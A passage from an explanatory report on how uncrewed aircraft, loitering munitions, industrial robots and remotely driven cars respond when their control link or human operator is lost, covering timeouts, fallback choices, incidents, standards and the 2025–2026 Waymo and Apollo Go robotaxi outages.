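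The model assumes that the munition encounters all N non-targets, although a real one destroys itself on the first object it attacks. If one genuine target is equally likely to appear at any point among the 40 others, and the munition always recognises it, the chance of a wrong strike falls to about 18%. But a circling munition may scan the same vehicle many times, which gives it more chances to misidentify that vehicle. Smoke, bad light and decoys could also raise f during a flight.

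Errors are unlikely to be independent either. Software that mistakes one tractor for a rocket launcher will probably do the same with the next tractor of that model. For a given average error rate, this makes an error-free flight more likely, but several munitions with the same software could all repeat the mistake.

An operator can stop some errors from becoming attacks. If the operator catches nine out of ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.001 and the risk over 40 non-targets drops to about 4%. If the link fails for the whole search and the munition may still attack, the risk returns to 33%. Outsiders can't do this calculation for real weapons without the error rate f, which the brochures for the Harpy, the Harop and the Switchblade 600 don't give.

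### Whether a decision goes stale

A munition that identifies every target correctly could still carry out an attack its commander no longer wants, because the commander approves the attack based on what is known at launch. If a family takes shelter beside a radar an hour later, a Harpy may destroy the kind of target its crew intended and kill people the crew would have spared. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute that studied the problem with the ICRC, describes the concern as greater distance in time, space and understanding between the decision to use force and its consequences (SIPRI 2020).

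A commander's decision to attack becomes less reliable the longer the munition flies. Suppose events that would change the commander's mind occur at random, once every three hours on average. The chance that none has occurred after t hours is e^(−t/3), which is 89% after 20 minutes, 51% after two hours and 5% after nine hours. The real rate might be far lower in an empty desert and far higher in a town where people are fleeing, so no single time limit would suit every attack.

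Defenders of these weapons can reply that armed forces have always acted on old information. Artillery crews fire at coordinates that an observer reported earlier, usually without seeing the target. A cruise missile may fly for an hour towards a building that planners chose days before. Automation in this area is not new either. The Washington research institute CNAS (2021) describes how an early US air-defence network came to send target updates to weapons without a person in between. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) includes munitions like the Harpy among weapons that have for decades been able to select and engage targets under defined conditions.

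This argument is a good answer to the view that every attack needs live information, because such a rule would forbid much ordinary artillery fire. It is a weaker defence of a long search over a wide area. A shell is aimed at a place someone has assessed, and it usually arrives within a minute or two. A cruise missile takes longer, but planners can study the building and its surroundings in advance. A loitering munition strikes wherever it finds a match, which may be beside a school that nobody considered. Its commander would need to assess the whole search area before launch and expect that assessment to hold until the flight ends.

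While its link works, a loitering munition can act on newer information than an artillery shell, because its crew has time to look again before the strike. Many models also let the crew call off the attack if a civilian appears. If contact is lost, the munition can act on much older information than a shell would.

This suggests setting two time limits before launch. A crew might allow two hours of searching under supervision but only a few minutes after the link fails. The shorter limit would work only if the munition could distinguish a lost link from a brief interruption.

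## How uncrewed aircraft detect and respond to a lost link

An autopilot cannot distinguish a brief signal loss from a lasting one when it begins, so it waits until the loss reaches a time limit set before take-off, then responds. The public manuals of PX4 and of ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, describe both the limit and the response.

### From the last signal to the fallback

The sequence has five steps:

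1. The ground station regularly sends a short message called a *heartbeat*.
2. The autopilot measures the time since the last heartbeat arrived.
3. When that time reaches a set limit, the *timeout*, the autopilot declares the link lost.
4. The aircraft carries out its link-loss default.
5. If the signal returns, preset rules determine when the operator's commands take effect again.

MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol* describes the message format that both autopilots use. Over a telemetry radio, each side typically sends one heartbeat a second and treats the other as disconnected after missing four or five. The format sets no limit on missed heartbeats because the right number depends on the channel.

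A heartbeat shows that something is transmitting, but not that anyone is in command. If the operator's program freezes, another part of the software may go on sending heartbeats, so the aircraft never starts its fallback even though nobody can steer it. *Heartbeat Watchdog* describes a feature of MAVSDK, a software library for drone applications, that stops the heartbeats unless the main program keeps renewing a timer. The feature is off by default and cannot detect that an operator has walked away from a working program.

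The opposite mistake is also possible, because heartbeats can stop while the operator is fine. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* lists a loose wire and an operator switching off the ground station among the causes. In ArduPilot's version for ground vehicles, the default timeout is five seconds, but *Rover Failsafes* warns that the fallback stays inactive if no ground station has ever connected.

Many drones have one link to a handheld controller and another to a ground station, each with its own timeout. A user can set the PX4 autopilot to ignore the loss of the handheld controller during a preprogrammed mission, so the aircraft may continue after losing that link but turn back after losing the ground station. If an accident report mentions only that "the link was lost", readers can't tell which link failed.

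### How long to wait

With a three-second timeout, a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 60 metres before it reacts to a lost link. If a pilot was steering by hand, the drone follows the pilot's last command for that distance. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* advises keeping the timeout short for that reason. But a shorter timeout also causes more needless fallbacks during brief interruptions.

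Suppose a link has 20 harmless interruptions an hour, lasting one second on average. If their lengths follow an exponential distribution, the share that outlasts a timeout of T seconds is e^(−T).

| Timeout | Distance flown at 20 m/s | Needless fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 m | About 7 an hour |
| 3 seconds | 60 m | About 1 an hour |
| 5 seconds | 100 m | About 1 in 7 hours |
| 10 seconds | 200 m | About 1 in 1,100 hours |

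If a drone waits five seconds instead of three before responding to a lost link, it avoids most of the needless fallbacks but flies another 40 metres first. Waiting ten seconds instead of five adds another 100 metres and avoids very few more. Real interruptions may not follow this pattern, because a drone that flies behind a building can lose its signal for much longer than the average.

The recommended time to wait before responding to a lost link varies widely. COEX's *Failsafe configuration*, for a small quadrotor, recommends 0.5 seconds for the handheld controller. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* gives a default of 60 seconds for the telemetry link. An aircraft flying at 20 metres per second would travel 10 metres in 0.5 seconds and 1,200 metres in 60. The longer timeout is less risky if the aircraft is following a stored route, because it still has a valid plan. It would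 be dangerous for a drone repeating a pilot's last stick movement towards a hillside.

Designers can avoid some of the trade-off by having the aircraft react in two stages. In PX4, the aircraft stops following the last stick command after a short timeout, then holds its position for a set delay in case the controller reconnects. If it doesn't, the aircraft returns or lands. The manual suggests a longer delay for long-range flights, where brief interruptions are common. According to *Plane Failsafe Function*, ArduPilot's software for fixed-wing aircraft also has a short and a long stage, and in the long stage the aircraft returns to its launch point by default.

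ICAO describes a similar permitted wait for larger aircraft, which it calls the *lost C2 Link decision time*. Its length should suit the airspace and the conditions of the flight, since a few seconds without a link matter more near an airport than over an empty ocean.

### When commands count again

The pilot does not always regain control as soon as the signal returns. After a long-stage fallback, ArduPilot's fixed-wing software reports that the radio signal is back but continues the fallback until the pilot chooses another flight mode.

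It makes sense for the aircraft not to obey the pilot's sticks as soon as the signal returns, because they may have moved during the interruption and the aircraft could lurch. If the signal is weak, control could also switch back and forth every few seconds. However, a pilot who does not know the rule may move the sticks, get no response and conclude that the link is still down. Investigators therefore need a log that records both when the signal returned and when the pilot regained command.

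### Five fallbacks and when each is dangerous

The autopilot manuals offer similar menus of fallbacks, and each of the main choices is dangerous in some circumstances.

| Fallback | What the aircraft does | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hovers, or circles if it has fixed wings | The link stays down until the battery or fuel runs low; other aircraft use the same airspace |
| Return | Flies to a stored place and usually lands | An obstacle blocks the way, satellite positioning has failed, or the launch point has moved, as on a ship |
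| Land | Descends where it is | People, traffic or water are below |
| Continue | Flies the rest of its planned route | The route relied on a pilot to avoid traffic or to cancel the flight |
| End the flight | Stops its motors or releases a parachute | People are below, or the aircraft could still have landed safely |

Several failures can occur together, as when a jammer blocks both the link and satellite positioning. When two failures call for different fallbacks, PX4 carries out the more severe one. So if link loss calls for a return and loss of position calls for a landing, the aircraft lands. This keeps it from flying home without knowing its position, but it could still land in the middle of a road.

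Developers have argued for years about whether an aircraft should react at all to a lost link. In *Copter GCS failsafe* (2014), a discussion among autopilot developers, one participant objected to a proposal that a drone should turn back whenever it loses its ground station. The participant saw no reason for the drone to return if the pilot still had a working handheld controller and the ground station was only displaying data. The drone should react, in this participant's view, only if the ground station was the pilot's sole means of control.

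US regulators hold that even a fully preprogrammed flight needs a control link so that the pilot can step in, according to a US National Academies publication. ArduPilot lets the operator set a drone to continue its mission after losing the ground station. This is compatible with the regulators' view if a second link works, but conflicts with it if the ground station was the pilot's only way to intervene. ArduPilot can also keep following commands from the ground station after losing the handheld controller. The forum post *Failsafe updates for radio, GCS, and battery... plus new FS_OPTIONS parameter* explains that the user must first enable the fallback for the ground station's link, so the drone still has a fallback if that link fails too.

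For a large aircraft under air traffic control, continuing the filed route may be safer than returning early. Controllers know the route and can keep other aircraft away from it, whereas a sudden turn for home could cross several streams of traffic. The route needs to end at an airport where the aircraft can land by itself or a safe area where it can come down.

### Choosing the default that does least harm

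Because the autopilot cannot know why the signal stopped, a default has to work reasonably well across several possible situations. One way to compare defaults is to estimate how likely each situation is and how much harm each default would do in it:

**expected harm of a default = the sum, over all situations, of (chance of the situation × harm done in it)**

In this example, the bridge drone loses its link either briefly or for the rest of the flight. It may be under the bridge deck, over a busy road on its way to the next bridge, or in the last metres of its landing. The harm scores below are invented and range from 0 for no harm to 100 for a death. In each cell, the first two numbers are the harm from a brief loss and a lasting loss, and the bold number is the expected harm.

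| Phase | Chance that the loss lasts | Hold | Return | Land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the bridge | 20% | 0, 40: **8** | 30, 30: **30** | 40, 40: **40** |
| Over the road | 40% | 0, 60: **24** | 2, 2: **2** | 60, 60: **60** |
| Last metres of landing | 10% | 0, 20: **2** | 5, 5: **5** | 1, 1: **1** |

Each fallback for a lost link is best in one phase of a flight and clearly worse in another. A drone that loses its link under a river bridge should hold its position, because climbing to return could drive it into the deck and landing would put it in the water. Over a road it should return, since a drone that waits too long may run out of power and come down in traffic. In the last metres of landing, it should finish landing.

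If link loss is equally common in all three phases, holding is the best single default, with an average expected harm of about 11. Switching defaults between phases reduces the average to about 4. Some autopilots already allow some of this switching. For example, ArduPilot can continue a landing that has begun, whatever its lost-link setting for the rest of the flight.

An operator can often choose well from rough estimates if they check how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the choice. Under the bridge, holding is better than returning unless the chance of a lasting loss exceeds 75%, so the 20% estimate could be far too low without changing the choice. Over the road, holding would be better only if fewer than about one loss in 30 lasted.

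A default with the lowest expected harm could still carry a small chance of killing someone, and a regulator may reasonably forbid it even if the alternative would destroy more drones. Frequent changes of default also make the aircraft harder to predict, which matters more in shared airspace than under a bridge. The method also assumes that the autopilot knows which phase it is in and that the aircraft then follows its default, which aircraft have failed to do in real incidents.

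### Four aircraft that flew on

On 2 August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in southern Maryland. It was supposed to return to its base but instead flew about 23 miles north and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. Operators switched to another ground station, regained control after about half an hour and landed it safely. The Navy blamed a software problem that kept the aircraft from following its preprogrammed procedure.

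On 13 September 2009, operators lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper during a combat mission over Afghanistan, and the drone continued towards the edge of Afghan airspace. A crewed US Air Force aircraft shot it down over a remote part of the north. The Reaper's operators knew that they had lost control, so detection on the ground worked. The Air Force's announcement did not explain whether the drone had a faulty lost-link route or failed to follow a good one.

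Operators lost contact with an Army RQ-7 Shadow during a training flight from Fort Huachuca, Arizona, on 31 January 2017. More than a week later, a hiker found it in a tree near Evergreen, Colorado, over 600 miles away. The Army's public account did not establish why the drone neither returned nor ended its flight near the base. The autopilot may have failed to detect the lost link, had an unsuitable default response, or failed to carry out a suitable one. Link loss also cuts off the operator's information about the aircraft, so people on the ground may be unable to tell whether it has crashed or is still flying.

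The last resort can also fail, as it did with a civil drone in Britain. On 4 July 2019, the pilot of the Alauda Airspeeder Mk II, a 95-kilogram racing drone prototype, lost control of it during a demonstration at Goodwood in southern England. The pilot's team used a kill switch, but it had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, until its battery ran out and it crashed about 40 metres from occupied houses. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reported in 2021 that the aircraft had not been designed, built or tested to any recognisable airworthiness standard.

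The Airspeeder failed to execute its crew's order to stop. A kill switch on the ground also needs a working signal to the aircraft, so it cannot replace a fallback that the aircraft starts by itself.

### The rules in December 2026

#### International standards

The first edition of ICAO's standards for the control link, *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2021), became applicable on 26 November 2026, according to its opening notice. States have to bring such standards into their own law, and some have started. For example, *Part 10F Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2024), from Sierra Leone's aviation authority (SLCAA), has a section on contingency and emergency procedures.

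The broader standards for operating remotely piloted aircraft across borders may not apply for years. Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems* gave the same November date for them, but ICAO's Air Navigation Commission recommended postponing it to November 2030, according to *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (Diotalevi, 2026). Diotalevi represents air traffic controllers on the ICAO panel that drafts these standards. In March, the Council of the European Union's *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026) proposed that member states support a postponement. It is unclear whether ICAO's Council approved it.

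The panel is also still working out how well a link must perform. Diotalevi reports that link delays might force controllers to leave more space around remotely piloted aircraft, especially near airports. That would contradict one of the panel's founding assumptions, that controllers could handle these aircraft like any others.

An uncrewed aircraft that strays, as the Fire Scout and the Reaper did, may be intercepted. The panel also approved the phrase "LOST C2 LINK" for radio calls during an interception. It wants military pilots to know that an uncrewed aircraft's collision-avoidance system stays active after link loss. A fighter that flies alongside to inspect the aircraft could therefore cause it to turn away suddenly without anyone ordering the turn.

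#### Europe

EU rules already in force require an authorisation based on a risk assessment for most flights beyond the pilot's sight, but an operator can submit a declaration instead for some flights below 120 metres. For declared flights beyond sight, EASA lists a maximum drone size of one metre over sparsely populated areas and three metres over ground that the operator controls. Separate EU product rules require many drones to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or, if that fails, to end the flight with less danger to others.

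For larger aircraft, EASA's *RPAS Command and Control (C2) Datalink* (2016) treats a link that cannot be restored as a loss of the pilot's ability to control the aircraft. Designers must assess how likely and serious this loss is, as they would for other failures. The document also specifies link performance by range, delay, availability and the rate of faulty messages, so a working link can still fail to meet the specification if it responds too slowly.

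#### The United States

The United States still has no general rule for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed one, known as Part 108, in August 2025, and the law required a final version by 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the rule was still under review at the White House budget office. Until it takes effect, operators must rely on waivers for particular operations. The proposal would let qualified operators fly beyond sight without waivers, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*.

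The proposal would require operators to ensure adequate communications coverage and have procedures for lost communications, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. The fact sheet does not prescribe a single fallback for every drone. That is sensible because the aircraft range from small camera drones to machines weighing 1,320 pounds, but it leaves most of the choice to operators and manufacturers.

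The case for a common procedure is stronger for larger aircraft that share airspace with airliners. RTCA, a US standards body, has published one, DO-400. Unmanned Airspace reported that it resembles the existing rules for crewed aircraft that lose radio contact, though it was not official guidance at the time. An FAA advisory committee also made recommendations for standard lost-link procedures. Losing the link differs from losing radio contact because a pilot in the cockpit can still look out for other aircraft, while an uncrewed aircraft has only its sensors.

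The proposed rule could also provide a rate of link failure, which the four incidents cannot. The best-known figures come from *The Washington Post*, which in 2014 examined records of more than 400 major US military drone accidents since 2001. It found that links had failed or been disrupted in more than a quarter of the worst crashes. That figure does not show how often links fail or how often the fallback works, because a drone that loses its link and returns safely never appears in a list of crashes.

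Under Part 108, operators would report each loss of control or communication and each drone's total flight hours, so the FAA could calculate losses per flight hour. To learn which default responses work, the FAA would also need to know what each aircraft was set to do, what it did and how long the interruption lasted.

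## When stopping is safe: industrial robots and road vehicles

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor stays where it is once its brakes close, whereas a drone falls if its motors stop. Stopping is therefore an easy default to choose for a fenced arm when messages stop arriving. The fence keeps people out of reach, no traffic comes up behind, and staff can restart the line later. A needless stop loses some production but hurts nobody, so designers can set a very short timeout.

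### Kinds of stop

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the firms that build robots into production lines. New editions of both parts came out in 2025. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) count 81 defined terms in the new Part 1, up from 38. Part 2 now includes much of a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people.

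A person triggers an *emergency stop*, usually by pressing a red button, and it must end every hazardous function. A *protective stop* starts automatically when a safeguard detects danger, such as an open gate, and must end the hazardous functions the safeguard covers. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, the standard's default reliability requirement is higher for the protective stop than for the emergency stop. That makes sense, because people near a robot depend on the protective stop every day, while the button is a backup they may not reach in time.

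Engineers also classify stops by what happens to the motors' power. These *stop categories* come from an electrical standard, IEC 60204-1.

| Category | Power to the motors | Effect on an arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | Brakes halt it, possibly off its planned path |
| 1 | Kept until the arm has stopped, then cut | It slows down under control |
| 2 | Kept on throughout | It stands still under power and can resume quickly |

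An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so that the machine ends up without power.

The fence doesn't protect a technician who has to work inside it, for example to teach the arm a new path. The technician then holds an *enabling device*, a switch with three positions, and the robot can move only while the switch is in the middle one. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either.

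A *watchdog timer* stops the robot if no valid message arrives within a set time, much as a drone's heartbeat timeout starts its fallback. The drone's timeout has to tolerate a much less reliable link.

Remote control adds the risk that someone far away starts a robot while a technician is beside it. According to IDEC, which sells safety switches, the 2025 revision adds material on local control, remote control and a "single point-of-control". The last term means that only one control station at a time can start the robot.

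### How a timeout becomes a distance

Some factories use sensors instead of a fence. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes installations where a laser scanner monitors two zones around the robot. The robot slows down as a person crosses the outer zone and stops when they enter the inner one. The inner zone has to be large enough that someone walking towards the robot can't reach it before it stops.

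The usual calculation, which *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) sets out, assumes that the robot keeps its speed during its reaction time and then brakes evenly. The person keeps walking throughout, so:

**required distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance**

Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react (including the watchdog's timeout), and then takes 0.3 seconds to stop. The person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the speed ISO 13855 specifies for a walking adult.

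| Movement | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person, until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.3) | 0.80 |
| Robot, before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Robot, while it brakes | | 0.15 |
| **Total** | | **1.15** |

The watchdog's timeout counts towards the reaction time because the connection might fail just as the person steps into the zone. The scanner's warning then never arrives, and the robot keeps moving until the timeout expires. Each extra 0.1 second of timeout adds 0.26 metres, since the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second. A five-second timeout like the one in ArduPilot's software for ground vehicles would add about 13 metres.

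*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives the full formula, which also allows for how far a hand can reach before the sensor detects it and for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot. With that paper's figures for a small, slow arm, these allowances make up about a third of the total.

Wear can matter more than the timeout. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), the required distance between a person and a robot grows from about 1.90 to 2.86 metres as the robot's condition worsens. A reaction 0.06 seconds slower accounts for 0.156 metres of the increase, and weaker braking for 0.70 metres. A person standing two metres away, who was just far enough from the robot before the change, would then be about 0.86 metres too close.

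The calculation is harder for robots that walk. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance and on where it is in its stride, so engineers can only use the longest stopping time they have measured. The humanoid may also be walking towards a person. Cutting its power, which is a good way to stop a bolted arm, could make it fall on someone.

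### When stopping does harm

A crane that stops abruptly leaves its load swinging. If the crane was travelling at 1 metre per second with the load on five metres of cable, the load swings about 0.7 metres past the hook before it turns back. A gradual stop under power reduces the swing but takes longer. After either kind of stop, the load still hangs over whatever is below. If an electromagnet is holding the load, a stop that cuts the magnet's power drops it.

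Grippers have a similar problem. If a gripper has trapped a worker's hand, freezing in place keeps up the pressure. Opening it would free the hand, but if the gripper were holding a heavy casting, opening it could drop the casting on someone's feet. No fixed default is right in both cases, so the robot would have to sense what it is holding. The first part of the ISO (2025) standard has a section on moving a robot without drive power, which rescuers may need to do to free someone after a stop.

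In remote surgery, if an instrument freezes inside a patient, breathing still moves the tissue around it. Pulling the instrument out automatically could be worse, because it may be holding a blood vessel closed. The instrument needs a safe way to hold or relax its grip briefly, but the main fallback is a surgical team in the room that can take over by hand.

A delivery robot that stops in a hospital corridor is usually just a nuisance. During a fire it could block the way out, so a better default would be to move to the wall before stopping, as long as its sensors still work.

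The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 excludes many of these machines. Hartmann and colleagues list medical robots, equipment for lifting or transporting people, and applications involving mobile platforms among the exclusions. Stopping looks like a good general rule for industrial robots partly because the standard covers the machines for which stopping usually works. For the others, designers have to compare the harm from each default action in each situation, as with the bridge drone.

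### What happens when a remote driver disappears

Road vehicles are among the hard cases because a stopped car obstructs the traffic behind it. The effect of a lost link also depends on what the remote operator was doing. In *remote driving*, the operator steers, brakes and accelerates in real time, whereas in *remote assistance* the operator only advises a vehicle that drives itself. If the link fails, a remotely driven car has no driver, while an assisted car can still steer and brake but may be unable to proceed without advice.

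The simplest fallback for a remotely driven car is to brake in a straight line. Suppose it is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and another car follows one second behind. Both can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. The following car needs about 7 metres more than it has to stop safely, so it hits the stopping car at more than 30 kilometres an hour. Gentler braking would give the driver behind more time, but the empty car would travel further without anyone watching the road ahead.

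Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) report in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that earlier simulations by some of the same researchers reached a similar conclusion. When a human driver was following on an urban road, a rear-end collision was likely even if the remotely driven car braked no harder than a person would.

Engineers distinguish three kinds of design by what a system can still do after a failure.

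| Design | After a failure | Example: a remotely driven car loses its link |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Gives up its task and moves to a safe state | Stops where stopping is safe |
| Fail-degraded | Carries on with reduced performance | Drives itself slowly to the roadside |
| Fail-operational | Carries on at full performance | Finishes the trip by itself |

To be fail-operational (able to keep driving safely) after losing all communication, a remotely driven car would have to be able to drive itself. A second mobile network makes a complete loss less likely, but Brettin and colleagues note that the vehicle's maker does not control the masts or how much other traffic the network carries.

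#### A stopped car is not always a safe one

A car that cannot continue its trip ends it in a stopped state called the minimal risk condition, where it can still be in danger, for example in the fast lane of a motorway at night. Brettin and colleagues therefore distinguish this condition from a *safe state*, in which the remaining risk is reasonable. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has argued for four years for a minimum standard in SAE's definition of the condition. In his view, a car that pauses in a busy lane to wait for remote help, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 instead of Level 4.

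A car may also be unable to carry out its planned fallback. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading each fallback twice, once for what the car is designed to do and once for what tests show it can do in a particular setting. Where parked lorries block the shoulder, a car designed to pull onto it may only manage to stop in its lane, and its grade for that setting should be lower.

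Shinde and colleagues also want the grade to depend on a cautious estimate of the success rate instead of the raw score, which matters a lot when there are few tests. If a car passes all 50 of its tests, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is at least 94%. A fleet that lost its link 1,000 times a year could then have up to about 60 failed stops without contradicting the test results.

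### Remote driving only where the car can stop by itself

Companies often present teleoperation as a way to take a self-driving car beyond the conditions it can handle. Brettin and colleagues examine what happens if the connection to the remote operator then fails. For example, a car might reach a construction site outside its *operational design domain*, the conditions its designers meant it to work in, and call an operator to guide it through, only for the connection to drop halfway.

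The remote operator was the backup for the car's software, but the operator cannot help once the link is lost. The software then has to bring the car to a safe stop on its own. But the car had requested help because its designers had not built the software to work in a construction site. The car might stop safely, or it might brake hard in front of a lorry or hit a worker.

Brettin and colleagues propose giving teleoperation its own operational design domain. A remote operator could drive or assist a vehicle only where the vehicle can carry out a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, the move that brings it to the minimal risk condition, without a connection. The vehicle might have a separate onboard system for this. In one of their examples, the self-driving software handles a motorway in dry weather but not in rain. The operator may take over in rain because the vehicle can still stop itself safely.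 Neither the software nor the operator may drive in snow, because the vehicle cannot stop itself safely there.

Other researchers have based the limits of remote driving on network quality. They have mapped where the signal is strong enough, planned routes to avoid weak spots and lowered the vehicle's speed as the connection worsens. Brettin and colleagues would keep these methods because they make the link fail less often. But the link can still fail, and these methods do not determine what the vehicle should do when it does. In the free corridor approach, the operator prepares for a failure by keeping enough empty road ahead for the vehicle to brake in, although this does not address the risk of being hit from behind.

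The stopping system would have to work in the same difficult places where the self-driving software failed, and Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that a vehicle with such a system is in effect at Level 4. That removes much of the appeal of teleoperation as a cheaper alternative to full automation. They reply that stopping is a narrower task than driving, which seems right for a construction site. To stop there, the vehicle must recognise workers, barriers and free space, but it need not work out which temporary lane leads to the exit. However, they have not built or tested such a system, and it remains to be shown how much easier stopping is. One of the four also works for Vay, a German company that operates remotely driven cars, although the proposal would restrict that business more than help it.

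They allow exceptions. In a flood or forest fire, driving a vehicle to people who need rescue may be worth the risk that it cannot stop safely if the link fails.

### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, then stalled hundreds of times. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But as the outage continued into the evening, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

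A small excess of requests can cause long waits. Suppose a company's assistants can answer 40 requests a minute and cars send 50. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue waits 15 minutes for an answer that might take 30 seconds. Stopped cars can block other cars, which may ask for help in turn. In pictures from that night, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another, and he suggested that poor handling of the queue could have made the delays spiral.

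The number of vehicles involved is less certain than some accounts imply. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). "Stoppages" is probably the better description, because one car can stop several times in an evening. In January, Waymo had told the state regulator only that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

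People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. SFCTA reported that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

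#### A shortage of people or a lost link

*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Some cars may therefore have lost their connection. But Smart Cities Dive quotes Waymo as saying that it then directed its fleet to pull over and park, and brought cars back to their depots in waves, which it could not have done if most of the cars had been out of contact. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

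For a car waiting at a junction, an assistant who does not answer has much the same effect as a broken link. A heartbeat timer would detect only the broken link, because messages still arrive when the assistant does not answer. The car would need a second timer that starts when it asks for help. If no answer came within, say, 30 seconds, the car could pull over, or cross under the four-way-stop rule when the junction was clear.

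Waymo changed its software so that it can tell the whole fleet about a regional outage. Cars that receive the message can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without asking for confirmation. Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to tell the city how many remote assistants it has for each car or when it would expand its capacity to respond.

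The new message should reduce the number of requests, but it reaches a car only while the link works. If the next power cut takes down the mobile network first, the cars will not receive the message or be able to send requests. A car could still detect the outage by treating several dark signals in a row as a sign of a power cut.

The fix also applied only to dark signals. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco around 4 July 2026. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service there in November after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets. In both cases, cars stopped in the way of traffic for a reason that the earlier update did not address.

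### Wuhan, March 2026

A lost link is a more likely cause of a similar failure in China. On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, part of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who put the number of stopped taxis at 100 or more. Although the doors opened, some passengers stayed inside for nearly two hours because traffic was passing close by. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed other vehicles had run into some of the stopped cars.

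Police called the outage a "system failure" without elaborating. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central system, because a fault in the driving software would be less likely to stop so many at once. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* also reported that an automated message in one car gave a "network issue" as the cause. ifeng's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states as fact that the lost connection triggered a fallback that stopped the cars where they were. Baidu had not published a cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

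According to one passenger, the car stopped on an elevated ring road and left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded. The car could therefore still move to a better place, but it did not do so by itself. If the lost-link explanation is right, Apollo Go's default left the car dependent on the kind of outside help that a lost link takes away.

Baidu suspended its service in Wuhan, and Chinese authorities stopped authorising robotaxis for several months. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported in July that authorisations had resumed. By August, passengers could again book Apollo Go cars in some outlying districts of Wuhan.

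China has also drafted a mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which its industry ministry opened for comment until 24 June, according to LexisNexis' *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026). As ifeng describes the draft, a vehicle must handle the situation with its onboard system when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This requirement is close to what Brettin and colleagues propose, and it would cover both an overloaded help desk and a network failure.

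### Rules in Germany and the United Kingdom

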